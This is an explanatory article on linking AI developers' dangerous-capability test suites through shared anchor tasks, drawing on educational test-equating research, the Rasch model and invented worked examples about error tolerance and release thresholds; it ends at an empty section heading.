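# How many shared anchor tasks are needed to link dangerous capability suites across AI developers

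## How shared tasks connect two developers' test suites

A dangerous capability suite is the set of tasks that one AI developer runs on its models to test whether they could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But each developer builds its own suite, so scores from different developers can't be compared directly. Testing specialists in education faced the same problem decades ago, when different groups of students took different versions of an exam. One common solution was to include some of the same questions, called anchors, in each version.

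How many anchor tasks two AI developers would need is an open question. No published study appears to link two developers' dangerous capability suites through shared tasks, so most of the evidence comes from tests of people, and some of it may not apply to AI models.

The suites differ, for good reasons, in the risks they cover and the methods they use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for autonomous AI research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds psychological manipulation and deception. Some developers compare a new model with an older one on public question sets, some test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck to an attack, and some have novices work through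 a simulated attack with and without the model.

### Two scores that do not compare

In a hypothetical example, Developer A's suite has 60 tasks, 40 on cyberattacks and 20 on biology. Developer B's suite has 50 tasks, 15 on cyberattacks and 35 on biology. Both totals include any anchor tasks. A's model solves 40 percent of A's suite, and B's model solves 60 percent of B's.

B's model may be more capable, B's tasks may be easier, or both may be true. The mix of subjects alone can also produce the whole gap. A single model that solves 22 percent of the cyber tasks and 76 percent of the biology tasks, whichever suite they come from, would score 40 percent on A's suite and 60 percent on B's.

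The same problem arises with two versions of one exam. *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* (Kolen, 1988) gives the example of a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with different questions each year. The averages alone don't show whether the students improved or the questions got easier.

Concluding that one model is "more dangerous" than another requires a further step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability tests measure what a model can do and do not measure risk directly. Two developers may also assume different attackers, such as a novice and a trained team, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) likens to "measuring a delta against a different zero". Anchor tasks can at best put capabilities on one scale, but they cannot determine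 what level of capability is dangerous in the hands of a given attacker.

### The anchor design

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), a handbook chapter on educational measurement, describes several ways to collect data that separate test takers' ability from test difficulty. In the simplest, one group takes both tests, so a difference in average scores reflects a difference in difficulty, provided that fatigue and practice do not interfere. In another, test takers are randomly assigned to one of the two tests, so the groups are about equally able. Neither works when developers run only their own models on their own tasks, because no model takes both suites and models are not randomly assigned to developers.

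That leaves the design called nonequivalent groups with an anchor test. Each group takes its own test, and both groups take the anchors. The analyst uses the anchors to estimate how much the groups differ in ability, and attributes the rest of the difference in scores to the tests. The SAT, the American college admissions test, used anchors this way as early as 1941.

Kolen gives an example in which two groups take different 100-question forms that share 20 questions. The first group averages 72 on its form and the second averages 77. On the shared questions, the first group gets 65 percent right and the second gets 75 percent. The second group therefore leads by ten percentage points on the shared questions but only five on the whole test, which suggests that its form was harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and warns that a proper method might reverse the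 conclusion. One problem is that a ten-point lead may not mean the same thing on easy questions as on hard ones. The logit scale described below addresses this.

Anchors are either internal, meaning they count towards the suite's score, or external, meaning the developer runs them alongside the suite and leaves them out of the score. The invented suites have internal anchors, so ten of them would leave A with 50 unshared tasks and B with 40. External anchors would require extra runs (a run is one attempt by one model at one task), but neither developer would have to alter its suite. Moses writes that in both cases the quality of the result depends on how well the anchors represent the two tests.

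Both developers must also run and score an anchor task the same way. Kolen advises putting shared questions in about the same position on both test forms, because position often affects difficulty. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents to position are probably the software tools, time limit, instructions and scoring. If B's models get better hacking tools than A's, a cyber task is not an anchor even if its text is the same in both suites.

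### Linking, and why it stops short of equating

Linking means placing results from different tests on one scale. Equating, its strictest form, makes scores on two versions of the same test interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating. The tests must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. Which test someone takes must not matter to them. The conversion between scores must be the same whichever group of test takers the analyst uses to estimate it, and converting from the first test to the second must be the exact reverse of converting back. Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that even good testing programmes do not fully meet.

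The two developers' suites can at most be linked, not equated, because their content differs too much to meet the first requirement for equating. Cyber tasks make up 67 percent of A's suite and 30 percent of B's, and Kolen writes that equating adjusts for difficulty and "not for differences in content". The suites would also fail the second requirement unless the developers agreed on tools and scoring.

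The closest parallel in education is the table that converts scores between the SAT and the ACT, two rival admissions tests. In one version of the table, mathematics made up half of the SAT score but a quarter of the ACT score. The conversion differed between men and women and between ethnic groups, which Moses attributes largely to this difference in weighting. A conversion between A's and B's suites could likewise differ between models that are strong in cyber and models that are strong in biology.

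Moses also reports that some specialists think such tables are worth producing only when scores on the two tests correlate at .866 or higher, the point at which knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. Checking the correlation requires test takers who took both tests, and A and B have none.

### From success rates to a linking constant

The Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, is the simplest tool for the job. It assumes that the chance of success depends only on the model's ability, θ, minus the task's difficulty, b:

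P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Turned round, the formula becomes

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = θ − b

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has log-odds of 0 and succeeds half the time. If its ability exceeds the difficulty by 1 logit, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if by 2 logits, 88 percent.

In an exam, each student answers a question once, so the question's success rate is the proportion of students who get it right. An AI model can attempt the same task many times, so it has its own success rate on each task. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, fitted the Rasch model to nine language models using 40 attempts per model and task. They fitted each category of task separately, such as refusing harmful requests or following constrained instructions.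 The Rasch model assumes that tasks measure a single ability, which is less plausible for a suite that mixes cyber and biology.

The Rasch model fits real test data less well than models with more parameters, as Moses notes for people and as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found for language models on most of the benchmark data it examined. But it is useful here because it leaves little to estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used a richer model in which each benchmark (a standard set of test questions) also has a slope. The data could not determine the zero of the scale or the size of its units, so both had to be chosen. In the Rasch model the slope is always 1, so only the zero has to be chosen.

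Suppose A and B each fit a Rasch model to their own results and set zero at the average ability of their own AI models. The two scales then differ by a single shift, called the linking constant. *linking and equating* (2014), a guide to Rasch measurement, calculates this constant by subtracting the anchors' average difficulty on B's scale from their average difficulty on A's scale. Adding the constant to every task difficulty and ability on B's scale converts them to A's scale. An ETS research report, *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model*, compares this plain average with three variants that remove some anchors or give them less weight, but all four methods produce a single number to add.

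We can do the calculation by hand with three anchors. Suppose each developer has one model and runs it 20 times on each anchor. These figures are also invented.

| Anchor | A's model succeeds | B's model succeeds | A in logits | B in logits | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 0.85 | 0.41 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 0.00 | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| 3 | 25% | 20% | −1.10 | −1.39 | −0.29 |
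| Average | | | −0.08 | −0.61 | −0.53 |

On any one anchor, A's logit is A's ability minus the difficulty, and B's logit is B's ability minus the same difficulty. Subtracting removes the difficulty, so each figure in the last column is an estimate of how far B's model is ahead of A's. The average is −0.53. Because each scale has its zero at its own model, this is also the linking constant: B's model sits at 0 on B's scale and at −0.53 on A's. (If a model solves an anchor every time or never, the logit is infinite and the simple average breaks down.)

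B's model, which scored 60 percent, is the weaker of the two. Under the crude assumption that all tasks within a suite are equally hard, A's tasks would be about 1.3 logits harder than B's, and B's model would score only about 28 percent on A's suite.

### What the other tasks cannot do

Only the three anchor tasks contributed to the estimated gap between the two groups of models. Under the Rasch model, the other tasks cannot contribute if each developer runs only its own models. The model predicts success from the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. Adding any number, say 2 logits, to the ability of all of B's models and to the difficulty of every task that only B uses leaves those differences unchanged, so the predicted success rates on those tasks stay the same. The predictions change only for the anchors, because A's results also bear on their difficulty.

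With ten internal anchors, the invented suites contain 100 different tasks, and 90 of them contribute nothing to the comparison between developers. If B wrote a thousand more tasks of its own, the gap between developers would be just as uncertain, although the new tasks would measure more precisely how far one of B's models is ahead of another. The same linking constant moves all of B's models onto A's scale, so an error in it shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction, and averaging over more of B's models does not remove it.

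The three anchors also give different estimates of the gap. It shrinks to −0.36 without the second anchor and grows to −0.64 without the third. Chance explains some of this variation, since 20 attempts give only a rough success rate, but a task may also suit one developer's models better than their general ability predicts. Linking error is the uncertainty that comes from the choice of anchors.

Something similar happens even on tests with thousands of questions. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, ranked language models on five benchmarks, first with all the questions and then with the half that least favoured any family of models. The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of pairs from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places,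 compared with 11 to 25 percent when the half was chosen at random with the same make-up. Comparisons between models with close scores therefore depend on the choice of questions, and a linking design has far fewer questions to choose from.

Adding anchor tasks helps only if the tasks are suitable. According to *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of methods for finding questions that favour one group, a short anchor set gives limited information for linking, but a longer one may distort the common scale if it includes unsuitable questions.

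Developers can also link suites without anchor tasks by sharing models instead. *Common person equating with the Rasch model* (1985) linked 14 forms of a reading test that had no questions in common, through people who had taken more than one form. Most linking of AI benchmarks works this way. Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks through 179 models, after dropping every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also links through models, since every model answers every question. Links through shared questions are rarer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* puts each language on the English scale using the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. Wang and colleagues describe work by Habba and colleagues (2026) that holds anchor difficulties fixed so that new benchmarks and models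 can be added without a fresh calibration.

A and B could both test a third model, or each could test the other's public release. A public release may refuse hazard tasks, though, and the Frontier Model Forum warns developers to check whether a low score reflects a refusal or a real limit of capability.

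## Deciding how much error the comparison can bear

How many anchors A and B need depends on how the comparison will be used, and ten might be plenty for one purpose but far too few for another. More anchors make the linking constant more certain, but no number makes it exact, so the developers first have to decide how far off it can be before it leads somebody to a wrong decision.

### Three uses of the same comparison

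The least demanding use of the comparison is to see whether two models are roughly alike. Suppose a government testing institute would examine B's model closely unless it were more than 2 logits behind A's. (At that distance, B's model would succeed 12 percent of the time on a task where A's succeeds half the time.) The three invented anchors put B's model 0.53 logits behind. If that figure is off by as much as a full logit, the true position lies between 1.53 logits behind and 0.47 ahead, so the institute would still be right to examine the model closely.

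Ranking the two models takes more precision. They are 0.53 logits apart, so an error of a full logit could reverse their order. The error has to be smaller than the gap, which for two models only 0.1 logits apart would mean below 0.1. If the error is too large to rank two models, an analyst can still report a tie.

A tie does not help a developer decide whether to release a model. Suppose developer A has set a danger threshold at 1 logit on its own scale, somewhat above its current model's score, and developer B wants to know whether its next model has passed that threshold. The answer depends on the linking constant.

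Developers already reason this way within their own companies. The Frontier Model Forum describes two arguments for judging a new model safe by comparing it with another model. The first is that the new model is broadly weaker than one that was safe without safeguards. The second is that it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, and will have the same safeguards. When the comparison is between two developers' models, a linking constant that places B's models too low could make either argument look sound when it isn't.

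Many thresholds also depend on comparison. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers say which capabilities would require safeguards, call for assessing what a new model makes possible beyond existing AI systems. The paper warns that this can gradually normalise intolerable risks. Linking error could make that worse. If a new model counts as "about as capable" as the last when the two are within half a logit, four such steps could add up to an increase of 2 logits.

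The same paper finds that thresholds often leave the attacker's skill unspecified. If the choice of skill level moves A's threshold by one logit, cutting the linking error to a tenth of a logit gains very little.

### The half-point rule in testing

Exam programmes call an error large enough to worry about a "difference that matters". Moses traces the term to *Technical Issues Related to the Introduction of the New SAT and PSAT/NMSQT* (Dorans, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1994), a memorandum from the testing organisation ETS. If two ways of converting scores differ so little that rounding hides the difference, no test taker's result changes. The usual limit is therefore half the reporting unit, such as half a point on a test that reports whole points.

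This is a test of practical importance rather than statistical significance, since even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant with enough data. Linacre (2004), in *When does a Gap between Measures Matter?*, calculates that a gap of 0.15 logits is significant once each of the two measures has a standard error of about 0.05.

Moses also repeats a warning against applying the half-point rule dogmatically, since two almost identical scores can round to different values. Liu and Dorans refined the rule by also considering unrounded scores. For a test given under altered conditions, they recommended a separate score conversion only if most of the people whose reported scores would change also had a nontrivial change before rounding.

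von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, applied the half-point rule to a professional licensing exam with 40 questions. About 10,800 people had taken one of two forms, and the researchers asked whether the conversion between forms differed for men and women. The standard deviation of scores was 7.17 points, so half a point was 0.07 standard deviations. Their measure of the difference never rose above 0.05, which looks like a pass. But at most scores the upper end of its 95 percent confidence interval was above 0.07, and they advised caution.

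A and B should take the same precaution and require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to fit within the tolerance. The tolerance is then a 95 percent half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval.

The half-point limit works poorly here because it would require the link to be far more precise than the scores are. Half a task on A's 60-task suite is 0.8 percentage points, or about 0.03 logits for a model that solves 40 percent of the tasks. If A runs each task once, chance alone gives that model's score a standard deviation of up to 6 percentage points.

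There is also no score report to round, so the closest counterpart to rounding is the release decision, which turns a position on a continuous scale into a yes or a no. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019), from a US nonprofit that advises on school testing, gives an example of how much the result can depend on where the line is drawn. Two test forms match closely, except that no raw score on one of them converts to a scale score of 200. The same share of students passes on either form if the pass mark is 198, 199 or 201, but the shares differ by five percentage points if it is 200.

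For hazard results, a difference therefore matters if it could move a model across the threshold, and how large it must be depends on how close the models are to the threshold. B's present model is at −0.53 on A's scale, 1.53 logits below A's threshold, so an error of half a logit would not change the verdict. The same error could change the verdict for a model at 0.7, which is 0.3 logits below the threshold.

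### Choosing half a logit

A and B have to choose a tolerance before they know where B's next model will fall. No published standard for hazard suites appears to exist, so they have to set their own and defend it. Linacre gives some reference points from other fields. If a 60 percent chance of success is importantly different from a 50 percent chance, a gap of 0.4 logits matters. In many educational settings, the smallest gap that an informed observer would definitely notice is about 0.5 logits, or half a school grade. A clinically meaningful change on one health questionnaire was also about 0.5 logits.

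Half a school grade has no meaning for hacking or virology, but logits can be converted to success rates for any task that fits the Rasch model. The table shows the success rate an analyst might infer for a model if the linking constant were off by the amount in the left column.

| Error in the linking constant | True rate 10% | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 logits | 8–12% | 44–56% | 88–92% |
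| ±0.5 logits | 6–15% | 38–62% | 85–94% |
| ±1 logit | 4–23% | 27–73% | 77–96% |

The invented example uses a tolerance of ±0.5 logits. An error of a full logit is too large for a safety decision, since a model that succeeds half the time could be mistaken for one that usually fails or usually succeeds. Halving the tolerance to ±0.25 would take about four times as many anchors, because error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of anchors. At ±0.5, the estimated gap of 0.53 logits would be just large enough to rank A's model above B's.

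The small numbers in the left-hand column matter because an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a high success rate. At 6 percent, a model succeeds about once in 16 attempts, and at 15 percent about once in six or seven. If the danger threshold lies at a low success rate, A and B may want a tighter tolerance.

### Half a logit in hours of human work

Success rates mean little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) converts difficulty into a more familiar measure, the time a task takes a person. It starts with 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The tasks range from single steps on a computer to software engineering and AI research, and each comes with the time it takes a person who knows the field but has not seen the task before.

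Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of these tasks, and of tasks from four other benchmarks, using only which models solved them. They had results for 51 percent of possible model-task pairs. They plotted the difficulty of the METR tasks against the logarithm of human time and found roughly a straight line, which accounted for 81 percent of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26.

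That unit isn't a logit, however. Unlike the Rasch model, the model behind BRIDGE gives each task a slope, a, which describes how sharply success falls off as difficulty rises:

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = a(θ − b)

An error of 0.5 logits is therefore 0.5/a units of difficulty, and it multiplies or divides the human time by 2.26^(0.5/a). Liu and colleagues report a slope of 3.92 for the METR tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional work. For the METR tasks, half a logit changes the time by a factor of 1.11, so a two-hour task could be estimated at anywhere from 1 hour 48 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. For GDPval, the factor is 1.45 and the range is 1 hour 23 minutes to 2 hours 54 minutes.

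The slope for METR is probably steep partly because of how Liu and colleagues scored repeated attempts. If a model succeeded in at least half of its attempts at a task, they recorded a success, so a success rate of 60 percent counted the same as 100 percent. A and B would count every run, which should give a gentler slope.

Another of their results allows a rough check. The best models released up to late 2025 succeeded 50 percent of the time on tasks that took people about two hours, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that took about 40 minutes. The difference between those success rates is 1.39 logits, and it cut the task length to a third. At that rate, half a logit changes the length by a factor of about 1.5. If A's threshold were a network intrusion that takes an expert eight hours, a tolerance of ±0.5 logits would let the threshold fall anywhere between about 5 hours 20 minutes and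 12 hours.

Liu and colleagues estimate that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every six months. At that rate, the half-logit tolerance equals about three and a half months of progress, or less if progress has sped up since. An error of that size could make B's latest model look a few months more or less advanced than it is.

It is less certain how well all this holds for hazard tasks. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on Cybench, a set of challenges from professional-level hacking competitions. For 92 percent of the tasks, the predicted time was between half and twice the fastest human time, but the overall fit was much weaker than for METR (an R² of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect). They also left out every task that no model had solved, and those may well matter most for a danger threshold. They leave knowledge-intensive tests, which would include biology,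 for future work. The conversion might work for the 40 cyber tasks in A's suite, but there is little reason to trust it for the 20 biology tasks.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

Near the threshold, B can mistakenly release a model that has passed it or hold back one that hasn't. The first mistake is usually far worse, so B shouldn't clear a model just because its estimated ability is slightly below the threshold.

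*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) turns this into a rule. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay release unnecessarily. The developer should release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to L. If a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, the limit is a probability of just under 1 percent. The paper applies the rule to tests that find no harmful behaviour. Starting from even odds, the regulator would need at least 915 such tests if the harm occurs once in 100 tests, and at least 92,097 if it occurs once in 10,000.

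The same rule determines how far below A's threshold a model's estimated ability must be for B to clear it. A half-width of 0.5 logits corresponds to a standard error of about 0.26. Assuming that linking error is normally distributed and the only source of uncertainty, and that B had no idea beforehand where its model would fall, B can clear any model estimated below the threshold if releasing an unsafe model is as bad as withholding a safe one. If an unsafe release is ten times as bad, the estimate must be at least 0.34 logits below the threshold, and if it is a hundred times as bad, 0.6 logits. With the threshold at 1, B's next model, estimated at 0.7, would pass if the two mistakes were equally bad but fail if an unsafe release were ten times as bad.

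This margin protects against a missed danger even when the link is poor, but it increases false alarms. The next table assumes the hundred-to-one weighting of missed dangers against false alarms and a model whose true ability is 0.6 logits below the threshold, so B should clear the model.

| Half-width of the link | Margin B must leave | Chance that B clears the model |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 logit | 1.2 logits | 12% |
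| ±0.5 logits | 0.6 logits | about 50% |
| ±0.25 logits | 0.3 logits | 99% |

In all three rows, a model exactly at the threshold has about a 1 percent chance of passing. So once B has fixed the cost ratio, extra anchors mainly reduce the number of harmless models B holds back. Industrial quality control involves the same trade-off. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) calculates that as the cost of accepting a bad process rises relative to the cost of rejecting a good one, the approval rule accepts fewer bad processes and rejects more good ones.

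The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who run part of a benchmark first, then run the rest if the early results come close to an area of concern. If B also responds to an alarm with closer testing, a false alarm may take some staff time and cause a short delay. That makes L larger and favors a wider margin. But if the link is uncertain by ±1 logit, B would retest most of its harmless models near the threshold, and the comparison would save it little work.

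Missing a danger is also worse than it looks for a single model. The linking error that lets one of B's dangerous models pass will also make B's next model look safer than it is, until someone re-estimates the linking constant.

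## The one-fifth rule and the evidence for it

A and B need to know how many anchors it takes to get a linking constant accurate to within half a logit. Educational testing has a guideline for this, the one-fifth rule, under which anchors should make up at least about 20 percent of a test. The rule has two versions, which give different numbers of anchors for suites as short as these.

### Twenty percent or twenty questions

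Johanson (1987), in *A study of item response theory equating with an anchor test design*, gives the rule as "the larger of twenty items or twenty percent" of the test, citing Budescu (1985). Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions*, give the same rule but credit it to Coffman (1971). Others credit Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984), which first appeared in 1971 as a handbook chapter. The rule probably grew out of the practice of large testing programmes, since neither Johanson nor Weber and colleagues mention a derivation. Weber and colleagues class it as a rule of thumb and note that few empirical studies have examined how many anchors a link needs.

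In this version, the 20 percent figure matters only for tests with more than 100 questions. On shorter tests, 20 questions is more than 20 percent, so a 60-question exam needs 20 anchors, a third of its questions.

Testing specialists usually quote a looser version of the rule, from Kolen and Brennan's textbook. This version has no 20-question minimum. For tests of 40 questions or more, it is enough for anchors to make up 20 percent of the test. For very long tests, about 30 anchors may be enough, even if that is less than 20 percent.

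Suppose A's and B's suites share 12 tasks. That is 20 percent of A's 60 tasks and 24 percent of B's 50, so it satisfies the looser version of the rule. The stricter version requires 20 anchors, eight more than they share, which would be 33 percent of A's suite and 40 percent of B's.

Weber and colleagues object that the strict form of the rule is impractical for short tests with hard questions. On a test of 30 hard visual puzzles, 20 anchors would outnumber the questions that differ between versions, which defeats the purpose of having two versions. A full simulated network intrusion is more like one of those puzzles than like a multiple-choice question.

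### Shorter anchor sets in real exams

The largest study of the question is Benton and Carroll's *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (2025). They split each of 1,000 real exams from two Cambridge exam boards into two shorter forms that shared some questions. They then divided the candidates into two groups and used one group's answers to the first form and the other group's answers to the second. Because every candidate had answered the whole exam, Benton and Carroll knew how scores on the two forms actually corresponded and could measure the error of each of 69 equating methods.

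The shared questions carried 18, 25, 33 or 40 percent of the marks on each form. Each group had between 50 and 2,000 candidates. In some trials the groups were equally able, and in others they were about 0.8 standard deviations apart on average.

Longer anchor sets reduced error, but the size of the reduction depended on the number of candidates and the ability gap between the groups. One traditional method assumes that candidates with the same anchor score would do equally well on the rest of the test, whichever group they belong to. With 2,000 candidates per form and groups far apart in ability, its typical error fell from 6.5 percent of the marks to 3.3 percent as the anchors grew from 18 to 40 percent of the form. With only 50 candidates per form, it fell from 8.1 to 6.8 percent. With 2,000 candidates and equally able groups, the longer anchor set reduced the error by less than a tenth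 of a percentage point. The anchors measure the gap between the groups, so their number matters little when there is no gap. A and B can't assume there is no gap between their models, because they are trying to find out how large it is.

Anchor length also mattered less with some methods than with others. Benton and Carroll tried a version of the Rasch model for questions worth several marks, and its error often changed by no more than one percentage point between conditions. With 50 candidates per form, 25 percent of the marks in common and groups far apart in ability, its average error was 2.9 percent of the marks, the lowest of all 69 methods. For a model that solves 40 percent of A's suite, that would be roughly 0.12 logits. In a quarter of the exams the error was above 3.7 percent, or about 0.15 logits.

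Those errors are small for so few anchors. The forms averaged 17 to 20 questions, so the anchor sets had only about three to eight. Every set was far shorter than the strict version of the rule requires.

Five anchors may not be enough for A and B, though. Benton and Carroll drew the anchors and both forms at random from a single exam, which one exam board had written and all the candidates had sat under the same rules. The anchors were therefore a fair sample of both forms. Two companies that write their own tasks, in different proportions of cyber and biology, can't assume that their anchors will represent both suites. Benton and Carroll also warn against reading too much into the comparison between anchor lengths, because they ran each length separately and drew new questions every time.

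Older studies mostly agree that shortening the anchor set does some harm, and that the harm is often small. Ricker and von Davier (2007), in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results*, found that bias, meaning error in a consistent direction, tended to increase as the anchor set got shorter. Two methods were less sensitive to anchor length than the others, and one of them was the same type of traditional method that did badly with short anchor sets in the Cambridge study. The size of the ability gap between groups may explain the disagreement, since anchor length hardly affected that method in the Cambridge study when the groups were equally able.

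In *The Effect of Anchor Length and Equating Method*, Yang and Houang (1996) used two forms of an exam, each with about 200 questions, 145 of them shared. They drew shorter forms at random and compared the results with each person's score on all 145 shared questions. Results tended to be more accurate with more anchors under all three methods they used. According to Weber and colleagues, the short forms had 60 questions, of which 12, 20 or 30 were anchors, and all three anchor sets led to similar results. Both descriptions can be right if the improvement was slight, which would be encouraging for A, whose suite would also have 12 anchors among 60 tasks.

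In *Exploring Alternative Test Form Linking Designs With Modified Equating Sample Size*, Wang, Qian and Lee (2013) used data from a large testing programme. They halved the anchor set and cut the number of people answering each anchor from about 2,000 to about 1,000. Neither form's results changed enough to matter in practice.

Unlike these studies, Hills and colleagues (1988) found a point at which the link broke down. According to Weber and colleagues, each test in the experiment had 45 unshared questions and 5 to 30 anchors. Sets of 10 or more anchors linked the tests well, but the set of 5 did not. Ten anchors were 18 percent of the test and five were 10 percent, so the result is equally consistent with a minimum number of anchors and a minimum percentage.

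### Links with two or four anchors

A few researchers have reported success with fewer than five. Johanson cites Wingersky and Lord (1984) and a simulation study by Vale (1986), *Linking Item Parameters Onto a Common Scale*, as suggesting that two good questions may be enough. Johanson also ran his own simulation, using two tests of 60 questions each, plus 4, 7, 13 or 25 anchors. Each test had 500 simulated test takers, and the two groups' average abilities differed by 1.3 to 3.3 standard deviations, a much wider gap than in the Cambridge exams.

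Of the five methods Johanson compared, only the characteristic curve method gave acceptable results with four anchors. It calculates the total score each person should expect on the anchors, once from each test's estimates, then chooses the conversion between scales that brings the two sets of expected scores as close together as possible. The plain average of differences used for A and B uses only the anchors' difficulties, whereas the characteristic curve method also uses how sharply each question separates strong from weak test takers and how easily people can guess the answer. In the Rasch model neither of these varies between questions, so the method would have much less of an advantage for A and B.

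Four anchors were enough because the simulation left out most of what goes wrong in practice. Johanson generated the answers from the same mathematical model that he then fitted to them, so the fit was perfect. Each anchor was also equally hard for people of the same ability in either group. Chance in the answers was therefore the only source of error in estimating the gap between the groups from a single anchor. With 500 people per group, that error was small, so more anchors had little to average out.

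Real tasks, however, can favour one developer's models. A's models may have seen a lot of the programming language one task requires, while B's may have trained on the research papers behind another. Testing specialists would call this a developer-by-task interaction, meaning that a task is easier for one developer's models than their overall ability predicts. Running the same task more times does not reduce the interaction. If a task favours A's models by one logit, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of that advantage. The developers can reduce its effect by using more anchors, so that tasks favouring A and tasks favouring B roughly cancel out.

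Even under ideal conditions, Johanson twice got an estimate of a question's difficulty that was wildly off for no apparent reason, and leaving such questions in completely distorted the link. In a set of four anchors, one such question would be a quarter of the evidence. He also had to regenerate the data whenever everyone in a group answered a question correctly or everyone missed it, which A and B can't do for a hacking task that none of B's models has ever solved.

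What counts as "acceptable" in this study may also not be acceptable to A and B. Johanson put all 120 unshared questions on one scale, correlated their estimated difficulties with the true ones, and compared that correlation with the one the true linking constants would have given. But a correlation can stay high when the linking constant is badly wrong. If the estimates were otherwise perfect but the constant was off by half a standard deviation of ability, the correlation would still be at least 0.97 in all three of his conditions. On a typical question in his simulation, that error is about three quarters of a logit, which is outside the tolerance of ±0.5.

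Johanson cautions against casually extending results from simulated data to real data. His study shows that four anchors can be enough when chance in the answers is the only source of error.

### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The one-fifth rule combines a number and a percentage, and most of the studies above changed both at once. Weber and colleagues tried to separate them in a simulation with tests of 20, 40, 60 and 80 questions. Anchors made up 5 to 25 percent of each test, so their number ranged from 1 to 20. Each group had between 25 and 1,000 simulated test takers.

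| Anchors as a share of the test | Average error in estimated ability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25.0 |
| 10% | 6.0 |
| 15% | 3.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 25% | 2.9 |

One unit of error is about one standard deviation of ability, so even the smallest of these errors would make a link useless. The averages are so large because they include groups of 25 and 50 people, for which the estimates often failed badly. With 500 people per group, the average error was 0.6.

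The error levels off at about 20 percent, but this is limited support for the one-fifth rule because the averages mix short tests with long ones. On a 20-question test, 5 percent is a single anchor, so some of the improvement from 5 to 10 percent must come from no longer relying on one question. Weber and colleagues also expected a larger share of anchors to help less on longer tests, which have more anchors at the same percentage. They found this for their estimates of how sharply questions separate strong from weak test takers, but saw no clear sign of it for their estimates of ability.

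Sinharay and Holland (2007), as summarised by Weber and colleagues, offer a better clue. They compared tests of three lengths in which anchors always made up between 42 and 45 percent of the questions, and the link improved as the tests got longer. However, the longer tests also had more non-anchor questions, so the extra anchors may not explain all of the improvement.

In a Rasch link, unshared tasks do not affect the linking constant, so 12 anchors would make it just as precise in a suite of 600 tasks, where they are only 2 percent, as in A's suite of 60. If anchors were always one fifth of the test, a 20-question test would have 4 and a 500-question test would have 100, and the error on the short test would be about five times as large. That may be why one version of the rule sets a minimum of 20 anchors and the other requires only about 30 on very long tests.

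The percentage still matters in two ways, and the more important for A and B is coverage. A suite of 600 tasks probably includes kinds of task that a suite of 60 does not, and 12 anchors may miss some of them. The linking constant would then be precise but might not hold for the kinds that the anchors missed. However, coverage is only loosely related to percentage, because 12 well-chosen anchors can represent a narrow suite of 600 tasks better than 30 poorly chosen ones.

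The other way applies to methods that work with total scores. They use the anchor score to predict how a group would have done on a test it did not take, so they need anchor scores that correlate closely with total scores. Internal anchors have an advantage here because they are part of the total. Suppose that all tasks vary equally and that any two of them correlate at ρ. The correlation between m internal anchors and the total score on a suite of K tasks is then

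r = √[ m(1 + (K − 1)ρ) / ( K(1 + (m − 1)ρ) ) ]

With ρ = 0.1, scores on 12 internal anchors in a suite of 60 tasks have a correlation of 0.81 with total scores. If the 12 anchors were external, the correlation would be 0.70.

Even here, the number of anchors matters more than their share of the suite. In a suite of 200 tasks, 12 internal anchors are only 6 percent of the total, but the correlation is still 0.77. Raising the share to 20 percent would take 40 anchors and increase the correlation to 0.92.

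When the correlation is weak, methods of this kind tend to correct too little for a gap between groups. This probably explains much of the traditional method's error in the Cambridge study, which found the largest errors when anchor sets were short and groups were far apart. The Rasch link does not depend on this correlation, so A and B can disregard it.

### Twelve anchors or twenty

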